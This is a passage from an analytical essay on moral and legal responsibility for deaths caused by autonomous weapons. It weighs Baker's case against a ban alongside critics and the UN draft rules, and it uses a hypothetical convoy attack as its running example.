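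This hardly weakens Baker's argument, because the officer who launches a torpedo or signs out an aircraft answers for their own decision. Spadaro also prefers to hold a human in control of the weapon directly responsible. But direct liability for a war crime usually requires a guiltier state of mind than command responsibility, under which it can be enough that commanders *should have known* about their subordinates' crimes. Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022), in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, explain what prosecutors would have to prove against someone who made the attack themselves.

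The clearest case for criminal liability is a user who programs the weapon to attack civilians, or is virtually certain that it will. A reckless user, who knowingly takes a serious risk without justification, might be guilty under Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, but many scholars think that user would not be guilty under the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court. Negligence is not enough under either treaty, although some countries punish it under their own laws or through military discipline. Nobody is criminally liable for an attack that was unforeseeable.

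The planner in version (a) might therefore be guilty under Additional Protocol I if they read the warning about civilians and took the risk anyway. If they carelessly failed to read it, they would probably face only national law or military discipline. The technician and the officer in version (b) would probably face the same, since failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime.

Version (c) is even harder to prosecute as a war crime. Bo and colleagues note that users are entitled to assume that a weapon's developers acted in good faith, which protects the officer. The manufacturer might be liable for assisting a war crime, but the Rome Statute requires that it acted for the purpose of making the crime easier to commit. Managers who hide a defect to keep a contract have a different purpose, and they may have acted before the war began, when the law of war crimes did not yet apply.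 The people most to blame morally could therefore be the hardest to convict under this body of law.

Liability becomes easier to establish after the first accident. A commander who knows that an aircraft has mistaken civilians for soldiers and keeps using it unchanged is knowingly taking a risk. Spadaro argues that the commander may have to withdraw the aircraft until it is fixed, or face command responsibility for crimes that human subordinates later commit with it. Withdrawing it would protect the next convoy but would not make anyone punishable for the attack on the first.

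Bo reports that another lawyer, Paola Gaeta, thinks it is unclear whether an attack caused by a system's failure legally counts as the commander's act at all. Bo wrote in 2025 that no one had been prosecuted for war crimes committed with autonomous weapons, so courts had not had to decide the question.

### Whether humans can hand responsibility to machines

Thompson Chengeta, an international lawyer who sat on the same advisory panel as Baker, also challenged the Canberra principles. The group that wrote them had called it a mistake to speak of delegating responsibility to weapons, because machines cannot make ethical choices and only follow their programming. In *A Critique of the Canberra Guiding Principles on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Chengeta (2020) replies that people can delegate a task to something that is incapable of doing it, and that engineers who design a weapon to make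 every critical decision without human control have handed it the job of making legal and ethical judgements. Chengeta would rewrite the principle to say that humans *should not* delegate responsibility to machines, and would ban weapons designed to have this effect.

The two sides are partly using "responsibility" in different senses. It can mean a job someone has to do or being answerable for the result. A parent who leaves a baby with a three-year-old has delegated the job, but is still answerable if the baby gets hurt. Chengeta is right that armed forces could delegate the job of judging targets, and the Canberra group is right that they would remain answerable for it. Baker's reply to the responsibility gap depends only on the second point. But the fact that armed forces could delegate this job is a reason to prohibit some weapons, even if there is always someone to blame.

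Chengeta also argues that people can be legally responsible for what a weapon does only if they have a certain level of control over it. The Canberra group says the appropriate use of a weapon depends on the context. Chengeta accepts this for control *in use*, such as a decision about where to send the weapon, but not for control *by design*, which depends on the limits its engineers have made possible. He thinks every weapon should meet a minimum standard of control by design, so that states can check for it before approving the weapon.

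This objection is right about a real omission. MADOC allows that some weapon might be under too little control in every realistic context, but neither Baker's 2018 article nor the Canberra principles identify one. A weapon that keeps learning after testing is a plausible candidate. The ICRC points out that the tests no longer show how such a weapon will behave, and Bo and colleagues report that some states have said they would never use one. The Canberra group observes that even self-learning machines follow their programming, but this does not answer Matthias's point that they are hard to predict.

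Chengeta also objects to the group's decision to set aside whether the weapons are acceptable. He argues that states could set that question aside for private military companies because their employees are able to obey the laws of war. With autonomous weapons, the question is whether the weapon itself is lawful, and guidance on using an unlawful weapon is worthless. This is a fair criticism of the principles as a complete policy, but it matters less to the argument about responsibility, since whoever launches an unlawful weapon is more clearly to blame than someone who launches a lawful one.

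### Control over a risk

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich (2019) gives a more exact account of a commander's control, which he defines in terms of orders. A commander controls an outcome if there is an order such that the outcome would occur if the commander gave it and would not occur otherwise. This must hold in all relevantly similar situations, so a lucky result does not count.

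If a commander orders an aircraft to bomb a particular compound, and it reliably does so, the commander controls the bombing even though a machine carries it out. If the order is instead to patrol a region and attack any legitimate target, the commander does not control whether the aircraft bombs one particular lorry, because in a similar situation it might have bombed another lorry or nothing. But the commander does control whether there is an armed aircraft over the region that might bomb something. Himmelreich calls this a *probabilistic outcome*, and argues that controlling it is enough to meet the requirement that people are responsible only for what they control.

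Himmelreich supports this with the case of a killer who has two captives and a machine that will kill one of them at random. The killer does not control which captive dies, but is obviously responsible. Because the killer, unlike most commanders, has evil intentions, Himmelreich adds a second case. The head of a mountain rescue team sends rangers to save an injured climber, knowing the rescue is dangerous, and both the climber and a ranger die. The head of the team may have done nothing blameworthy, but still has to answer for the decision to take the risk.

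This explains why the torpedo operator is responsible without knowing which submarine the torpedo will hit. It also lets Baker answer Sparrow's claim that commanders do not control what the machine decides. Commanders still control whether to expose people to its decisions, and they know any such machine will sometimes make mistakes. Himmelreich thinks this holds even for a machine that "goes rogue" and deliberately attacks the wrong people, as long as someone could have foreseen that it might.

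A drawback is that the commander becomes responsible for something less than the killing. The outcome the commander controls is that the aircraft bombs some targets or none, which is hardly more than the fact that the commander launched it. Himmelreich accepts this and concludes that the commander is answerable for taking the risk, but perhaps not for the bombing as such. The article leaves open when a commander is also *blameworthy*, and how unlikely a result can be before it no longer counts as part of the risk. Schieman, in *The Soldier’s Share*, makes the bolder claim that our moral understanding of war is enough to determine blame for any wrongful killing by an autonomous weapon.

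Himmelreich's more modest conclusion fits the officer in version (c) of the convoy example. The officer knew that aircraft sometimes hit the wrong target, and chose to send this one. The survivors can reasonably demand to know why, and whether the mission was worth the risk as the officer understood it. If they get good answers, it would be unfair to blame the officer for a defect the manufacturer had hidden.

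## Why Baker thinks the gap does not justify a ban

Suppose that, unlike in the other versions of the convoy attack, nobody behaved badly. The planner set narrow engagement criteria, the technician installed every update, and the manufacturer tested the aircraft thoroughly and reported the results honestly. The aircraft still kills forty refugees, because frost on the canvas of their lorries gives the lorries the heat pattern of a missile launcher. No tester had thought of this, and even a very careful one would probably have missed it.

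Baker's work suggests two answers about who is responsible. Under the Canberra principles, people answer for unintended effects only if they could reasonably have foreseen them, so nobody would answer for these deaths. But according to the King's College London card, Baker holds that a handler answers for a dog even when it goes rogue. The two answers are consistent if the officer who signed out the aircraft is accountable but not to blame. This is an inference, since the publisher's summary of Baker's 2022 book does not mention unforeseeable deaths.

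Sparrow accepts that some deaths in war are accidents, and this looks like one. If a freak gust carried a shell into the refugees, few people would look for a culprit. A defender of Sparrow could answer that the aircraft, unlike the wind, selected a target. But the aircraft was searching for missile launchers, as its planner intended, and misidentified the lorries. That is closer to the gust than to Sparrow's own example, in which the aircraft correctly identified a surrender and attacked anyway, which is harder to call an accident.

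Although nobody predicted the frost, everyone involved knew that the aircraft would sometimes attack the wrong target. If tests showed about one mistaken attack in every thousand missions, an air force that flew five thousand missions should have expected about five, without knowing when or where. Whoever accepted that rate, probably a minister or a senior general, may bear more responsibility than the officer who signed out the aircraft that night.

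### Whether every death needs someone to blame

Sparrow's first premise is that a just war requires someone who can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it. Simpson and Müller (2015) argue in *Just War and Robots’ Killings* that it matters more whether the weapons distribute risk fairly.

The argument starts with the example of a bridge. An engineer must build it to a sensible standard, an official inspects it, and drivers must obey the weight limit. If it collapses because the concrete contained too much sand, the engineer is to blame, and probably the inspector too. If it collapses because someone drove a seven-ton lorry over it when the limit was five tons, the driver is to blame. But if a once-in-300-years rainstorm brings down a properly built bridge, nobody is to blame for the deaths. Making the bridge strong enough to survive would have taken money that could do more good elsewhere.

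Simpson and Müller call the reliability that a system must have its *tolerance level*. For an autonomous weapon, this would include how often it may attack the wrong people. Governments would have to test and license weapons against this standard, engineers would have to build to it, and commanders could use the weapons only in the conditions it covered. If the standard allowed one attack on a civilian for every hundred on combatants, and everyone did their part, some civilians would die without anyone being to blame. Simpson and Müller accept this. They think that the civilians had a right not to be attacked, but that a right can sometimes be overridden without anyone doing wrong. They also allow that a company may owe compensation for a good drug's rare side effects, and a state could owe something similar to the families of the dead.

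Simpson and Müller do not think that saving lives overall is enough to justify a risk. To show why, they use an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying. Options E and F below are Lenman's, and Simpson and Müller add G and H.

| Option | Risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
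| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Option F saves more lives than E, but it makes a million people five times more likely to die than if nobody had acted. Option G is also unequal, but it makes everyone safer than before. Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons can be like G, because the attacking side's soldiers escape the danger altogether and civilians on the other side face less danger than they would from human troops. Option H would be fairer, but no weapon offers it.

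On this view, autonomous weapons must put civilians at less risk than an all-human force would, and at as little risk as technology allows. Simpson and Müller admit that it is hard to know whether the weapons will generally meet the first condition. They expect some to meet it, most obviously in air-to-air combat, underwater, in space and on nearly uninhabited land.

Simpson and Müller treat the civilians on the other side as a single group, but an aircraft that is safer on average could still be more dangerous for people who drive lorries on frosty nights. For those people the weapon would be like option F, and by Simpson and Müller's reasoning it is not enough to tell them that their neighbours are safer. The comparison with human troops also assumes that the war would happen anyway. Simpson and Müller concede that such weapons may make leaders too willing to go to war, but they do not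 answer that objection.

### From accountability to policy

Even if some killings by autonomous weapons fall into a responsibility gap, that alone does not show that states should ban the weapons. According to the publisher's summary, Baker argues that the challenges of trust and reliability, control and accountability, and motives and dignity are each significant, but that even together they do not justify a ban.

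1. If states should ban autonomous weapons because they sometimes kill civilians with nobody to blame, then states should ban every weapon that sometimes does so.
2. Artillery, bombs and guided missiles sometimes do so, even in careful hands.
3. States need not ban all of these weapons.
4. So blameless deaths are not a sufficient reason to ban autonomous weapons.

In his replies to the ICRC and Human Rights Watch, Baker appeals to weapons that are already accepted. Extending this method to deaths for which no one is to blame is an inference.

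Baker also wants rules that states will keep. In the article for The Strategy Bridge, he asks for "rugged and realistic rules" and warns that an ethics of war based on very high ideals almost inevitably ends in pacifism. He grants that autonomous weapons might never be reliable enough to attack individual fighters in a crowded city. But he writes that it is much easier to imagine one lawfully defending a warship against incoming aircraft, a use that a total ban would also prohibit.

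A ban could also lead to more deaths. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Lukas Filler argues that commanders do not escape blame simply by refusing to use AI. If a tightly constrained system would distinguish civilians from soldiers better than the human alternative, a commander who rejects it accepts foreseeable and avoidable harm. This supports Baker's case only where such a system exists, and Filler also holds that nobody may use a system they cannot reliably understand in the setting at hand.

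### If blameless deaths became common

The first step of the reconstructed argument is the weakest, because it can matter how often a weapon leaves nobody responsible. Sparrow's premise is about weapons that typically do this, not about rare accidents with artillery.

Suppose that a human force kills 100 civilians a year and someone is to blame for 80 of the deaths. An autonomous force in the same war kills 50, but someone is to blame for only 10. The autonomous force causes half as many deaths, but nobody is to blame for 40 of them, compared with 20 for the human force. Most civilians would surely prefer to live near the autonomous force. But more families would learn that nobody was to blame for their relatives' deaths, and officers who seldom face blame may become less careful over time.

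This seems a better reason for strict regulation than for a ban. In a footnote, Simpson and Müller suggest that the law could demand perfect reliability even if morality does not, because the incentive might prevent many unjust deaths. Strict liability for every failure would be too harsh if the penalty were prison, but it could work well if manufacturers and governments had to pay.

### Several reasons at once

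A ban could also rest on several objections together. Baker's comparisons answer them one at a time. He compares autonomous weapons to a torpedo, whose users do not know which target they will hit; a sniper, who cannot hear a target's voice; and a dog, which cannot bear blame. A weapon that has all of these features, and that an army can copy by the thousand, may have no accepted counterpart. The comparisons therefore do not show by themselves that the combined objections fail to justify a ban.

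Some arguments for a ban have little to do with accountability. Simpson and Müller mention that autonomous weapons could make it too easy to start wars, let governments fight without much public consent, and leave fewer soldiers in a position to refuse to fight an unjust war. They consider these concerns serious enough that their own argument does not settle whether the weapons are permissible overall.

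Baker told UNSW that one argument against a ban is that it would not stop malign actors and would give them an advantage over everyone who obeyed it. Simpson and Müller oppose a ban too, but they think the 1997 landmine treaty undermines this sort of argument because it shows that many states will give up a useful weapon. Baker and colleagues find the treaty less reassuring because the United States, China and Russia never joined it.

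### What investigators would need

Accountability does little good if nobody enforces it. In The Strategy Bridge, Baker pointed out that outsiders often cannot tell whether a weapon is in autonomous mode. He used this against the claim that such weapons violate human dignity, because he finds it awkward to regulate war on the basis of violations that nobody can see. But anyone investigating a death would face the same difficulty. An armed force could blame the software for an operator's decision, or hide the fact that the software made a decision.

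An investigator would therefore need a record of which mode the weapon was in and who selected that mode. To explain the attack on the refugees, the investigator would also need the engagement criteria as the planner entered them, the software version, the manufacturer's test results and the sensor data, which would be the only evidence of the frost.

In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a monograph for the US Army War College, Deveraux (2026) proposes rules for authorising autonomous weapons and investigating unintended attacks. Before each mission, specially trained staff would work through a checklist covering the weapon's flight path, the area where it may attack and how long it may operate without human contact. Senior headquarters would authorise the most controversial weapons, and brigades or even battalions could authorise the others. After an unintended attack, a team with technical expertise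 would examine the whole mission, and the military could keep a database of mishaps like the one it keeps for aviation safety.

Deveraux adds that such an attack doesn't have to involve firing a commander or an operator. This suits the frost case, where the most useful result would be for engineers to test every similar aircraft in cold weather. But Deveraux would send the reports to the people who develop the weapons, train with them and use them, so a victim's family might never see the reports.

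Filler proposes tamper-resistant logs that connect every death to the human decisions that authorised it. He distinguishes accountability from traceability, which is the ability to reconstruct how a system reached its output. Good records can help with both. Filler thinks AI systems may leave better evidence than people do, because human decisions under stress have always been hard to reconstruct.

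Records can also help the people responsible escape blame. Filler describes "moral car washing", in which senior leaders plead that they had too little knowledge or control, and their subordinates are blamed instead. A log that named only the last person to approve a mission would make this easier. Filler therefore wants design compromises, shortcuts and accepted risks to be traceable to particular people. In the frost case, that would include whoever decided that one mistaken attack in a thousand was acceptable.

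### Good-practice rules instead of a ban

In 2020, Baker and colleagues proposed the Montreux Document, a guide for states that hire private military companies, as a model for regulating autonomous weapons if the UN talks reached deadlock. They thought a ban was unlikely, partly because no major power supported one and because states had tried and failed to outlaw bombing from aircraft in the 1920s and 1930s. Efforts to ban private military contractors had also failed before Switzerland and the ICRC brought together the states and experts who produced the Montreux Document. The document is not a binding treaty, but Baker and colleagues consider it very influential.

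A similar document for autonomous weapons could include a request that states keep the records Deveraux and Filler describe. But a state could ignore the request without breaking a treaty, and the states with the most to hide would have less reason than others to comply.

Chengeta's objection that good practice cannot make an unlawful weapon lawful would also apply to such a document. He argues that existing law prohibits weapons designed so that humans cannot keep judging whether the harm to civilians would be excessive.

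Taken literally, this would also prohibit a homing torpedo, because the crew that fires it can make no further judgements after launch. Chengeta is more persuasive about which question comes first. If some designs are too unpredictable for anyone to use lawfully, states need to identify them before writing advice on using the rest. A good-practice document could start with a list of those designs.

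### What the UN drafts would prohibit

Many current proposals combine prohibitions with rules for use, so rejecting a total ban does not decide whether to accept them. Chengeta wrote in 2020 that campaigners wanted to prohibit unbridled autonomy in selecting and attacking targets, not all autonomy in weapons. CCW GGE LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), a draft from the UN's group of governmental experts, would have states refrain from making or acquiring autonomous weapons that they could not use in compliance with international humanitarian law, except the few they needed for training and countermeasures. States could use other autonomous weapons if they followed that law.

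A July 2026 draft was more specific about accountability. According to an ICRC working paper (2026), it would prohibit the use of these weapons where their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires, and would require the weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Baker could accept much of this without supporting a total ban, since the first rule resembles the Canberra group's principle of reasonable foreseeability. That rule would not have saved the refugees, but it would prohibit the weapons most likely to cause deaths that nobody could foresee.

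Governments had already agreed in 2019, as Deveraux notes, that "accountability cannot be transferred to machines", and the draft under discussion in March 2026 repeated the point. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) welcomed it, but added that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. The principle rules out blaming the machine but leaves open who is to blame instead, and whether anyone is. The chair of the group discussing the draft told Reuters, in a report carried by ThePrint, that some want new rules to bridge supposed accountability gaps, while Russia, the United States and others think existing law is enough.

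A conference in Geneva in November 2026 did not resolve that disagreement. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia rejected both the word "negotiate" and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". The 128 countries in the talks agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus, and the experts will report back in 2028, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). A future requirement to keep traceable records could therefore be binding or optional, and any one of those countries could block it.
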